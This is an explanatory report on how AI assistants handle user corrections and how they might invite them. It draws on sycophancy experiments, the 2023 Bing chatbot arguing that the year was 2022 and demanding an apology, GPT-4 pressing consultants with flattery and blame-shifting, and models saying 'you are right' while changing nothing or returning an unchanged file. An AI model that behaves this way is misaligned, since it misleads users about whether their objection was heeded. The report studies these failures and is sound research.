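Some users may be careful with an AI because they think it can suffer, and companies now publicly disagree about how to treat that possibility. In October 2026, Business Standard reported that Anthropic was banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, so a user who types "wrong again, for heaven's sake" would not break it. People who know only that a ban exists might still wonder how blunt they can be.

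Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. His objection is about control, so it would stand even if every user corrected the models freely.

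## How should an assistant reply when a user says it is wrong?

An assistant's reply to a correction shows the user whether objecting was worth the trouble. Suppose the assistant writes that 14 March 2026 is a Friday, and the user says it is a Saturday. If the assistant fixes the mistake, the user has a reason to speak up next time. If it argues, or apologises and writes "Friday" again, the user may fix the next mistake by hand. This is partly a guess, since researchers have mostly studied how assistants respond to a challenge, not whether users challenge them again. But some users see no point in objecting, and the replies to their earlier objections are a likely reason.

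When a user says it is wrong, an assistant can mistakenly give in to a bad objection or argue against a correct one. Making it more or less stubborn makes one of these errors rarer but the other more common, so to avoid both it has to find out who is right.

### Giving in

The question "Are you sure?" contains no information about what the answer should be. But in a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues, language models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user asked it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The models must therefore have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment among several findings that models change their answers under pressure.

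*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often models switched to the answer in a user's rebuttal. They switched more often when the rebuttal contained more reasoning. GPT-4o mini, for example, switched 37.6% of the time when the user argued the point fully and 4.2% when the user gave the least reasoning. But on average, models switched 84.5% of the time after a casual reply that the study calls the "sure" rebuttal, compared with 56.1% after a fully argued one. This suggests that they were not just weighing the arguments. An assistant should not give a user's confidence more weight than the user's reasons.

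Being in a conversation may make some models more likely to side with a user who challenges them. GPT-4.1 sided with the challenger 36.2% of the time when the challenge came from a user it was talking to, and 26.5% when it acted as a judge of the two answers. GPT-4o mini did so less often in conversation (37.6%) than as a judge (46.1%), so a company could not rely on having the model act as a judge to make every model less likely to give in.

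If an assistant gives in whenever a user objects, a user who is mistaken leaves with a wrong answer that the assistant has confirmed. A user who is right gets the same agreement, so the agreement doesn't help either of them tell who was right.

### Arguing down

A well-known case of a chatbot arguing against a correct objection dates from February 2023, days after Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reprints much of the conversation, which a user had posted on Reddit. The user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022, and gave the current date as 12 February 2023. The user pointed out that 2022 could not be in the future. Bing apologised for its mistake but then changed the current date, which had been right, to 12 February 2022.

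Bing then invited the user to check the date on a phone or other device. The phone showed 2023, and Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus. After a few more rounds it wrote, "You have not been a good user." It finally told the user to "admit that you were wrong, and apologize for your behavior", and supplied a button for doing so. This reversed the repair that Goffman describes, in which the offender apologises to the person who complained.

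The evidence consists of screenshots. Willison considered whether they were fake but decided that they fitted too well with other strange conversations people were reporting. Microsoft did not dispute them when asked. A spokesperson said the company expected mistakes during the preview and wanted feedback on them (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*).

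Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, attributed replies outside the "designed tone" to long sessions of 15 or more questions. Fortune (2023) reported that the company was experimenting with letting users restart a conversation and choose its tone. A restart would have ended this user's quarrel with Bing, but the session's length does not explain how the quarrel began, because Bing had the year wrong early on. Bing needed to look up the date and accept the result.

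The user does not seem to have found the episode very embarrassing. The Reddit post sarcastically called Bing's customer service "amazing", and the people who shared it were laughing at Bing. When users are certain they are right, an insulting reply from a machine may waste their time more than it embarrasses them. A user who was less sure what year it was might have given up much sooner.

A politer assistant can be harder to argue with. For *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Kellogg, Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues studied Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's work, and classified the persuasion methods in its replies. In *LLMs Are Manipulating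 Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) counts 244 consultants. The 72 may be the members of that larger group who tried to check the model's work.

When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be thorough, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the consultant as "we" the analysts. Some of its apologies shifted blame to the consultant. In one, it apologised for the confusion but added that the consultant seemed not to have provided any financial data.

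Downes (2026) objects to the study because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the task may not have had a correct answer. Downes would also expect a business student to defend an analysis against a professor, and thinks a model asked to validate its answer is doing what people do. These are fair points. Many of the consultants' prompts asked for clarification or justification, and more statistics are a reasonable response to that. If nobody can say which brand was the right choice, it is hard to say which of the consultants' objections GPT-4 should have accepted. The flattery and apologies are harder to excuse, because they gave the consultants no further reason to believe the recommendation.

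Language models can abandon correct answers when someone asks "Are you sure?" and also defend a doubtful recommendation through several rounds of questions. Alnasser and colleagues cite research by Kumaran and colleagues that could explain both behaviors. It found that models are overconfident in their first answer and also overreact to contradiction, so the same model can hold to its answer in one conversation and give it up in the next. The consultants often asked GPT-4 to support its answer, which may have led it to keep defending that answer.

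### Saying "you are right" and changing nothing

Most experiments on models giving in to users record only whether the model changes its answer. Alnasser and colleagues also coded how the model treated the user. Their 210 questions covered health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, and were split equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. Fourteen models answered the questions and then received six kinds of scripted challenge, each in mild, medium and strong wordings.

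| Kind of challenge | What the user disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence | What the claim rests on | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | Whether the model understands the subject | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Whether experts would agree | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
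| Role | Whether the model has any right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| Accountability | Whether the advice is safe | "That advice could cause real harm." |

Some challenges suit only certain questions. A challenge about qualifications, for example, makes little sense when the question is what the capital of France is. Three kinds of challenge applied to facts, three to explanations and five to advice, which made 2,310 combinations of question and challenge. The fourteen models gave 32,340 replies in total.

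One of the fourteen models, Llama 3.3 70B, then coded every reply, including its own, on four layers: the original claim, authority, social response and support. Models kept the original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and substituted a different one in 1.5%. They kept speaking as the authority in 75% of replies and deferred to an outside expert or source, or to the user, in the rest. They validated the user by apologising, praising or sounding agreeable in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2%. They gave reasoning in 56% of replies and named a source in 12%.

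About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those (nearly one in five of all replies) kept the claim unchanged, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. An apology was therefore a poor sign that the claim had changed. Apologies became more common as the wording got harsher, from 22.5% after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones. In one example, a user doubted a model's claim that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model answered "You are right!", repeated the same date, and apologised for the error.

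The 85% includes some good replies. When a user called the length of a US presidential term "baseless", one model said it understood the user's scepticism and then cited the article of the Constitution that sets the term at four years. People also open disagreements with token agreement, as Pomerantz observed, and listeners understand it as such. But a user who stops reading at "You are right" will think the assistant has accepted the objection. Alnasser and colleagues worry that users may mistake an apology for a correction. Their experiment could not show how often this happens, because no users read the replies.

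The 65% figure is not a score out of 100, because the researchers applied the scripted challenges to right and wrong answers alike. The challenges gave the models no new information. Two language models judged about 96% of the first answers to factual questions correct, so on those questions a model should almost always have kept its claim. Only around 40 of the 980 factual answers were wrong, which is too few to show much about how models treat a user who has found a real error. Explanations and advice had no comparable measure of correctness. The coding is also approximate. The coding model's labels for what happened to the claim matched a human expert's 71% of the time, about as often as two experts' labels matched each other. Much of the disagreement was over how far a claim had been revised.

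The results for advice are harder to judge. Models referred the user to an outside authority in 28% of replies about advice (57% for health and 49% for law), compared with 6% for facts and 3% for explanations. One model had suggested painkillers such as ibuprofen to a user with frequent migraines. After the user warned that the advice could cause real harm, it apologised and called the migraines a clear sign that the user needed a professional evaluation. That may well be true, but the model had been told about the migraines from the beginning and the warning added no medical facts, so any referral belonged in the first answer.

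Models also kept their advice less often when users said they had no right to give it than when users questioned its basis. The rate was 6.7 percentage points below their average for advice in the first case and 9.4 points above it in the second. Models differed greatly. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%, but more capable models were not consistently less likely to drop theirs. After a factual correction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 22.8 points more often than usual, while the small DeepSeek model did so 25 points less often. A way of objecting that works well with one assistant could therefore mislead a user who switches to another.

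### Does giving in cost an assistant trust?

If users trusted an assistant less whenever it changed its position to suit them, companies would have a commercial reason to prevent this. The evidence on whether users do is mixed. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot, which opened with a balanced overview and asked for their opinion. The chatbot then either took the person's side or kept giving arguments for and against. It also either praised the person, with phrases like "That's an excellent point!", or stayed neutral in tone.

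Among people who received praise, the chatbot that changed sides seemed less authentic than the one that didn't (average ratings of 3.55 and 4.03 out of 7), and this lowered their trust in it. When the tone was neutral, the chatbot that changed sides seemed more authentic (4.09 versus 3.71), and trust in it was also higher. Across both tones, changing sides made no significant difference to how authentic the chatbot seemed.

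A chatbot that changed its position to match the user's lost trust only if it also flattered the user. Sun and Wang suggest that agreement and praise together make people suspect a motive, while agreement alone seems sincere. The finding needs replicating, because people who received praise rated the chatbot 4.97 for how complimentary it was, against 4.81 from the others, which is a small difference to have such an effect. The participants were also sharing opinions about cars, and they might judge a change of position differently if the assistant had abandoned a correct calculation.

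Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) trusted a sycophantic model more than a less agreeable one, rating it 6–8% higher for competence and reliability and 6–9% higher for integrity. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) found that people distrusted an agreeable model but still relied on it. Sixteen participants followed the model's answers through all three parts of a task without being able to look up the correct ones. Fifteen of them said its answers were not reliable or accurate, and twelve gave its tendency to agree with them as the reason.

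An assistant that argues against a correct objection might persuade the user as well as annoy them, even if the user trusts it less as a result. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps the environment. Those whose chatbot opposed everything they said trusted it less than the others did, but 59% of them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who heard both sides and 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed. Only the difference between 59% and 31% was statistically significant. The question had no right answer, so the study did not test whether a chatbot can talk people out of a fact.

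Users' trust is a bad guide to how an assistant should reply, because they may trust it more for agreeing with a mistake and less for a disagreement that helped them.

### What a good reply contains

The assistant should briefly thank the user, check the claim, change its answer only if it finds a reason to, and say what changed. This recommendation combines the findings above, and no study cited here tested the whole sequence on users.

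The assistant should thank the user for raising the point, and say "You're right" or "I apologise" only after checking whether the user is right. If it opens with either phrase and the user turns out to be wrong, it must invent a correction or contradict its own first sentence, as the model did in the Berlin Wall example. It should also leave out praise, since people reacted badly to it when a chatbot had just changed its answer to agree with them.

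Checking means consulting something other than the assistant's earlier answer, such as a calendar, the user's document or a fresh calculation, rather than repeating the claim with more confidence. The assistant doesn't need to check objections about things the user knows best, such as how to spell their own surname or what they meant by "make it shorter", and asking for proof would be irritating. A minor objection, such as one about a comma, doesn't justify a page of research, because a user who has to read it will hesitate to object again.

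Good reasons to change an answer might include a document the user has supplied or an error the assistant finds when it redoes the calculation. The user's insistence or irritation is a weak reason, and so is the user asking for a third time, unless the assistant didn't check properly the first two times.

If the assistant says what it changed, the user can see whether the objection had any effect. In the WildChat conversation about a browser extension, the assistant agreed that a name field was missing but sent back the same file. If it had needed to state which line it had added, it could not have named one.

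Suppose the assistant has drafted an invitation to an event on 14 March 2026, and the user objects to the day of the week.

| What the check shows | A suitable reply |
|---|---|
| The assistant wrote "Friday" and the user is right | "Thanks, the 14th is a Saturday. I've changed the day in the first line and left everything else as it was." |
| The assistant wrote "Saturday" and the user is mistaken | "Thanks for checking. 1 March 2026 is a Sunday, so the 14th is a Saturday and I've left it. It was a Friday in 2025, in case you had that calendar open." |
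| The date and day match, but the user thinks the event is on the Friday | "The 14th is a Saturday, but I can't see which day you booked. If the booking says Friday, I'll change the date to the 13th." |

The reply to the mistaken user is the hardest to write. It gives a reason the user can verify in a few seconds and offers an innocent explanation for the mistake, as a tactful colleague might. If the explanation is wrong, the user can still say so. A bare "I made no mistake", which one model in the Edinburgh experiment wrote about the atomic number of oxygen, would have been just as accurate but given the user much less to check.

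### Easier objections need more checking

An objection is evidence that an answer is wrong, and its strength depends on how selectively users object. Suppose that an assistant's answers are right 90% of the time, and that users object to 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, 10 are wrong and draw 6 objections, while 90 are right and draw 4.5. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that a user has objected to it, is:

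6 / (6 + 4.5) = 57%

Now suppose the company makes objecting easier, and users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. They catch 8 errors instead of 6, but their false objections rise from 4.5 to 18. The chance that an answer is wrong when a user objects to it falls to:

8 / (8 + 18) = 31%

Odds give the same result. Before a user objects, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. An objection multiplies those odds by the percentage of wrong answers that users object to, divided by the percentage of right answers they object to. That factor is 60 / 5, or 12, in the first case and 80 / 20, or 4, in the second. Users who object more freely catch more errors, but each objection is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

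These figures are invented, and real objections may be even weaker evidence that the assistant is wrong. In the WildChat conversations that Huang studied, users pushed back 23.8% of the time when the assistant wrongly disagreed with them and 19.3% of the time when it rightly did. An objection therefore multiplied the odds that the assistant was wrong by only about 1.2. If the assistant was right in 90% of such disagreements, an objection would raise the chance that it was wrong from 10% to about 12%. People defending an opinion are probably less selective about when they object than people checking a date, so an assistant should treat the two kinds of objection differently.

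How much the extra objections help or hurt depends on how the assistant responds to them. The table shows how many answers out of 100 remain wrong, assuming that whenever the assistant rightly accepts an objection, it also finds the correct answer.

| What the assistant does | 60% and 5% object | 80% and 20% object |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 10 | 10 |
| Always gives in | 8.5 | 20 |
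| Checks, and judges 80% of objections correctly | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Checks, and judges 95% of objections correctly | 4.5 | 3.3 |

An assistant that always gives in corrects slightly more answers than it spoils when users object selectively. When objecting is easy, it corrects 8 wrong answers but spoils 18 right ones, which doubles the number of wrong answers it started with. An assistant that checks objections can also do worse when objecting becomes easier. With these rates, easier objecting reduces the number of wrong answers only if the assistant judges more than about 87% of objections correctly.

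Designers want users to object to more wrong answers, but not to more right ones. Making it less awkward to object does not by itself help users tell the two apart, so the easier it is to object, the more important it is for the assistant to check an objection before accepting it.

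## How can an assistant invite correction?

An assistant can respond only to objections that users raise. It can encourage them to object by showing that it wants to hear about mistakes and by making mistakes easier to point out. Researchers have barely tested this with AI assistants, but they have spent decades studying what makes junior staff speak up to captains, surgeons and managers.

### Hints in the cockpit

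First officers, the second-in-command on an airliner, tend to correct captains by hinting. In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave 157 male pilots at three major US airlines eight short descriptions of incidents and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In one, captains read that a first officer was flying toward a storm 25 miles away, and first officers read that a captain was. Captains preferred commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers preferred hints, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean" (a "return" is an echo on the weather radar). In *Variation in Crew Communication*, Fischer did a similar analysis of 1,569 requests and found that captains used commands 36% of the time and first officers 10%.

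Both ranks became more direct when the situation was more dangerous. First officers' use of statements like "I think we need to deviate right about now" rose only from 4% of requests to 16%, and hints were still their first choice. Fischer and Orasanu found a similar pattern among 376 pilots from three European countries, with a smaller gap between the ranks. Hinting isn't inevitable, though, since some of the European first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

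Brown and Levinson's formula correctly predicts that rank matters, but it is less accurate about embarrassment. Pilots did not generally become more indirect when a mistake was more embarrassing for the person who made it. American first officers were blunter about a captain's embarrassing errors when the risk was low and more indirect about them when the risk was high, which is when passengers most need them to be direct.

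Hints may still work. Fischer and Orasanu asked another 63 pilots how well various remarks would get them to act while keeping a good atmosphere. Captains rated a first officer's hints above commands, and both ranks liked remarks about what "we" need to do, especially with a reason attached. But these pilots were reading a list of corrections, so they already knew that something was wrong. A captain who is busy flying might not realise that a comment about the weather is a correction. Hospital staff also hint. In the simulations in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, an obstetrician deliberately made errors, and lower-ranking colleagues mostly challenged those errors indirectly. As the title suggests, they may have had good reasons not to sound alarmed in front of the patient.

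*Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examined cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 and found that a crew member had raised a safety concern in all but two. The others' responses varied, and some ignored or rejected the concern. Because the sample contains only accidents, it can't show how often a warning prevented one. It also can't show what people kept to themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a 1992 report on 249 British airline pilots, in which nearly 40% of the first officers said they had at some point failed to communicate a safety concern.

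An assistant should treat a hint as a possible correction. If a user types "the 14th, really?", it should check the calendar again before replying. This kind of listening seems to help people. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) analyzed 412 incidents and found that it restored a team's understanding of what was happening, which made the incidents less severe.

### Leaders who ask

In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation. The senior surgeon encouraged some of them with statements like "Your opinion is important" and told others, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told each student to cut without burning first, although their training had taught them to burn and then cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared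 with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. This experiment is stronger evidence on whether asking for challenge helps than Ginnett's comparison of good and worse captains in *Behavioral Characteristics of Effective Crew Leaders* (1989), which cannot settle the question because good captains may be better in many ways at once.

That is a large difference, but the experiment had no group whose surgeon neither encouraged nor discouraged speaking up. Perhaps most students speak up unless someone tells them not to. If so, an encouraging remark from an assistant that never tells its users to keep quiet would have little effect.

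Training juniors to speak up may achieve less than changing how the senior behaves. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, found that a workshop on speaking up did not make anaesthesiologists speak up more in a simulation. The two experiments involved different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is still a reason to change the assistant before trying to teach users to contradict it.

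Juniors also learn what to expect by seeing how their team treats mistakes. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, calls a team psychologically safe when its members share a belief that nobody will embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. A nurse at one hospital told Edmondson that because the drugs were so toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. A nurse on another team there said, "You get put on trial!" Among 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, those that felt safer did more to learn, such as asking for help and talking about errors.

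*Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) looked at what leaders contribute by surveying 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safest speaking up, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. The gap between doctors and the rest was smaller in units whose doctors were "inclusive", meaning that they invited and appreciated other people's contributions. Differences in inclusiveness accounted for about 55% of the variation between units in how safe staff felt. But the same staff rated both how safe they felt and how inclusive their doctors were, and people who feel safe may simply describe their doctors more kindly.

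Nembhard and Edmondson argue that an invitation loses its effect unless a constructive response follows it. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2021) reports experimental evidence of something similar. Coutifaris and Grant randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for criticism and others to share criticism they had already received. A year later, only sharing had made teams feel safer. In interviews two years later, they learned that asking had failed because leaders became defensive or didn't act on the answers. Leaders who shared criticism had publicly committed themselves to keep doing so, and their employees opened up in return. Among chief executives who hadn't been assigned to do either, both habits were associated with top teams that felt safer, so the correlations alone would have made both look like good advice.

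### What a machine can borrow

Much of juniors' reluctance to speak up comes from the senior's power over them. In *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital*, students who wrote comments about the obstacles named hierarchy 11 times, unknown consequences 4 times and good manners only twice. One feared embarrassing a superior and receiving worse teaching as a result. An assistant has no such power and doesn't hold grudges, so users have much less fear for an invitation to relieve. A friendly sentence from a chatbot is therefore unlikely to have anything like the effect of the surgeon's script.

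The surgeon's "Your opinion is important" may also have worked because students took it to mean that their doubts were worth voicing. That could matter to a user who thinks the assistant knows far more than they do. The finding about defensive and inactive leaders should also apply to an assistant, because users can see whether an objection changed anything even if they don't believe it has feelings.

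It is more doubtful that an assistant can invite correction by sharing criticism of itself. Coutifaris and Grant think this works for leaders because they become vulnerable and their teams respond in kind. An assistant risks nothing by listing its faults, and users may know that. The leaders also had a year with the same people, while many conversations with an assistant last a few minutes.

When colleagues share a chat, differences in rank can again make it harder to correct the assistant. If a manager has just praised the assistant's draft, a junior colleague who corrects it also contradicts the manager. The assistant cannot remove that risk through its wording, but a private way to report the mistake might.

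A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that had an assistant use any of the techniques below and measured how many of the errors people noticed were then reported. The sample wordings are therefore untested suggestions, and the evidence for them comes from related tasks.

### Naming the weakest step

An assistant that has converted a list of prices might add, "I used January's exchange rate. If a number here is out of date, it's probably that one." This saves the user effort, because they know where to look. It also lowers their risk of looking foolish, because the assistant raised the doubt first.

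Users soon stop noticing the statement that "AI can make mistakes" because it appears under every answer. Most of them already know it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Participants then marked the phrases they liked and disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" drew about four likes for every dislike, while "AI can make mistakes" drew about 1.5. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to give specific advice on checking instead of repeating vague warnings. These ratings measure what people like to read, though, and people can ignore a notice they like.

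*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false answers, concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a standard warning made no difference to how medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. In another, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in all three subject areas tested.

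Those descriptions covered a system's habits, but an assistant naming its weakest step has to judge a single answer. It will sometimes name the wrong step, and users may then check the faulty one less carefully. It should say nothing when no step stands out, because if every answer comes with a weakest point, users will learn to skip that line as they skip the standard warning.

### Asking what the user knows

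Some mistakes depend on facts that only the user has. An assistant drafting a notice to end a lease could ask, "What start date is on your copy of the lease?" The user can then correct a wrong date by supplying information they know best, without having to compose an objection and with little risk of embarrassing anyone.

An assistant should leave its own assumption out of the question. "I've assumed 1 April. Is that right?" makes "yes" the easy reply, as agreement usually is in conversation, and a busy user may give it without opening the lease. An open question, such as "What date does the lease give?", takes slightly more effort but can't be answered without a date.

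An assistant should ask the user only questions it can't answer itself. If the lease is already in the conversation, the assistant should read it. Otherwise it is handing its work back to the user, who could fairly complain, like one person surveyed by Kelley and colleagues, that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". When only the user knows the answer, the assistant should ask a short question, because if it guesses wrong, the user will have to catch the mistake later.

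Companies can't count on an invitation to check the assistant's answers to protect them from blame. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Users can be held responsible too. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing citations that an AI had invented.

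### Offering two readings

When a request is ambiguous, an assistant could write, "I took 'next Friday' to mean the 20th, but you might mean the 13th. Which is it?" The user can then correct a wrong guess by choosing the other date, without having to say "no". If the assistant only asks "Does that look right?", the user has to notice the mistake unaided and then disagree.

Inviting correction could often be useful, because the most common source of trouble in the Claude.ai conversations was the assistant misreading vague requests. No direct test of this turned up. The closest result is that people were less likely to adopt an AI panel's answer when one member dissented, which suggests that seeing an alternative makes any answer easier to reject.

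Saying "14 March 2026 is a Saturday, although you may have it down as a Friday" gives the user a reason to doubt a correct answer that the assistant could have confirmed with a calendar. An assistant can reasonably offer two readings when it is unclear what the user meant. For a question of fact, it should find the answer and mention a second one only if the evidence is divided.

### Admitting an earlier mistake

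An assistant that finds its own error can say, "The total I gave you earlier was too low because I left out March. I've corrected it, and the other totals don't use that figure." This shows the user that the assistant fixes mistakes calmly, so they can expect that pointing out the next one will be less awkward and more likely to get it fixed.

Some leaders in Coutifaris and Grant's study shared criticism they had received from other people. An assistant's closest equivalent is to mention an error the user has already caught: "You spotted a wrong date in the last draft, so I've checked the other dates against your calendar." This expresses the appreciation that Nembhard and Edmondson recommend and shows that the assistant acted on the correction. Such visible action was missing when leaders only asked for criticism.

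The admission has to be true. An assistant that invented a small slip to seem approachable would deceive the user and give them a false reason to distrust the rest of its work. Even a true admission could make people doubt answers that were right, so the sample wording says what the error did not affect. Leaders who shared criticism did not lose their reputation for competence, but users may be less forgiving of a product. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people were unenthusiastic about text that described AI getting things wrong and much preferred to read that it was improving.

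### Flagging a mistake without a message

A small button beside each paragraph, labelled "Something's wrong here", would let users object without typing or deciding how to phrase a complaint. People who hesitate over wording might benefit most. In a shared chat, a second option, "Flag this privately", would also let them object without an audience, provided that the flags stay private and a manager, for example, can't read them later.

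People seem to welcome the chance to report errors. Respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues liked statements that they could give feedback and that it would help improve the tool. But feedback that goes only to the company doesn't fix the wrong answer the user is reading. A flag corrects the assistant only if it makes the assistant recheck the flagged paragraph.

A brief comment that something looks wrong may be enough to help an assistant correct it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested answers with deliberate errors, such as a swapped name or a missing crucial point. When a short comment identified the problem without giving the solution, as in "I think the location is wrong", Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the error successfully in 90.9% of cases, compared with 81.7% when there was no comment. The difference of about nine points suggests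 that it helps to know where the problem is. The high figure without a comment suggests that an assistant could find many mistakes by rereading its work before asking the user to.

A language model wrote the comments in that study, and they were always about a real error. Real users will also flag paragraphs that were right, so the assistant has to check each comment before changing anything.

### Agreeing on terms at the start

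Users can also say at the start how they want disagreements handled. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* includes a ten-minute exercise in which each member of a team writes a "collaboration preamble" for important conversations. The preamble describes how the model should treat them, what sort of pushback they want and what the model should flag. The guide reports no results. Its suggested instruction "push back if my assumptions are wrong" mainly gives the assistant permission to contradict the user. "Tell me what you're uncertain about" does more to help the user contradict the assistant.

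Most users never say unprompted how they want an assistant to handle doubts, so an assistant beginning a long task could ask, "Shall I stop whenever I'm unsure of a figure, or finish the report and list the doubtful ones at the end?" If the user chooses the list, questioning a figure on it is part of what they agreed to, so it should feel less like criticism. In a team chat, the question also shows everyone else that corrections are expected. It isn't worth asking for a task as short as a two-line email, because it would take longer to read than the email.

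Terms can also demand too much. In another exercise in the guide, participants must send at least three messages that refine, push back on or redirect the first answer before they consider it complete. This may help people who accept every answer. But when the first answer is already right, participants will have to invent an objection, and an assistant that gives in too easily will then make the answer worse.

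### Harshness towards people

If assistants teach users that bluntness is welcome, users might start being blunt with colleagues too. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, tested a version of this worry at the University of Zurich. They had American employees who supervise other people use ChatGPT to write a public statement about a dangerous toy and to get advice on an ethical dilemma. Some participants had to praise ChatGPT and tell it to feel proud, and some had to blame it and tell it to feel ashamed. Others had to express anger or stay neutral.

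Participants then wrote an email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate called Jamie who had forgotten a step in testing a product. Two raters who did not know which group each writer was in scored 151 emails from 1 to 5. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08 for hostility and 2.78 for disappointment, compared with 1.21 and 1.61 for emails from people who had praised it.

After taking a certain tone with a machine, people can take a similar tone with a person, at least within the same session. But Bernays and colleagues report no difference between the blaming group and the neutral one, so the gap could exist because praising ChatGPT made people gentler with Jamie. They also report no spill-over from anger. The participants were following instructions, and those who had to scold ChatGPT may have guessed that the researchers expected a harsh email. It is unknown whether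 the effect lasts until the next morning.

The experiment is not a strong argument against inviting correction, because users can correct an assistant without blaming it, for example by saying "the 14th is a Saturday." Telling ChatGPT to be ashamed did not clearly improve its answers. Raters scored their improvement at 3.32, compared with 2.84 after neutral requests, a difference small enough to be chance. Praise scored highest (3.70), but anger also helped (3.53), so some users may learn that losing their temper works. An assistant can make this less likely by fixing a mistake the first time someone mentions it. It should also ask for corrections to the work. An invitation like "Tell me off if I get this wrong!" asks for the behaviour that preceded the harsher emails in the Zurich study, though it may sound disarming.

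### One exchange, written twice

A parent organising a school trip asks an assistant to work out the price per child and write to the other families. The coach costs £540, museum tickets cost £6 each, and the class has 45 children. Five of them aren't coming, but the parent forgets to say so.

In the bad version, the assistant puts £18 in the letter and adds, "I've worked out the perfect price for your trip! Does everything look good? AI can make mistakes, so please double-check all details." The organiser suspects this is too low and types, "Is £18 enough?" The assistant answers, "You're absolutely right, and I'm so sorry! I've raised it to £20 to be safe." The assistant has treated a hint as an order. Neither of them has found out what was wrong, and together the families will pay £20 too much.

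In the good version, the assistant writes the same letter but adds, "I've put £18 a child, which is £6 for the ticket plus an equal share of the £540 coach. How many children are going?" The organiser types "40". The assistant replies, "Thanks, that makes it £19.50, because fewer children are sharing the coach. I've changed the price in the second paragraph and nothing else." The organiser has corrected the price without having to notice the mistake or tell the assistant about it.

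This still fails if the organiser copies the letter and sends it without reading the note underneath. For a letter going to 40 families, the assistant would do better to leave the price blank until it knows the amount.

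## How can one measure whether users feel free to contradict an assistant?

To find out how many errors users notice but don't mention, a researcher has to know where the errors are and ask users privately what they saw. Hospital researchers have used this method to study whether staff challenge a senior physician. In *Do Residents and Nurses Communicate Safety Relevant Concerns?*, 59 physicians and 18 nursing staff helped to anaesthetise a simulated patient. On the researchers' instructions, the senior physician created seven critical situations, including ordering two potentially fatal drugs. Where only speaking up could prevent harm, participants recognised the danger 66% of the time but challenged the senior physician in 28% of situations. Where they could fix the problem without speaking, 65% did so.

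### Planting the errors

A similar experiment with an assistant needs tasks that participants can check. For example, each participant might fill in an expense claim from twelve receipts. The assistant reports the amount on each receipt while the participant sees the same receipt on screen. Participants who compare the two can be sure when the assistant is wrong, whereas a hard medical question would mostly test their knowledge. The researchers should pay a bonus for an accurate claim, so that participants have a reason to care.

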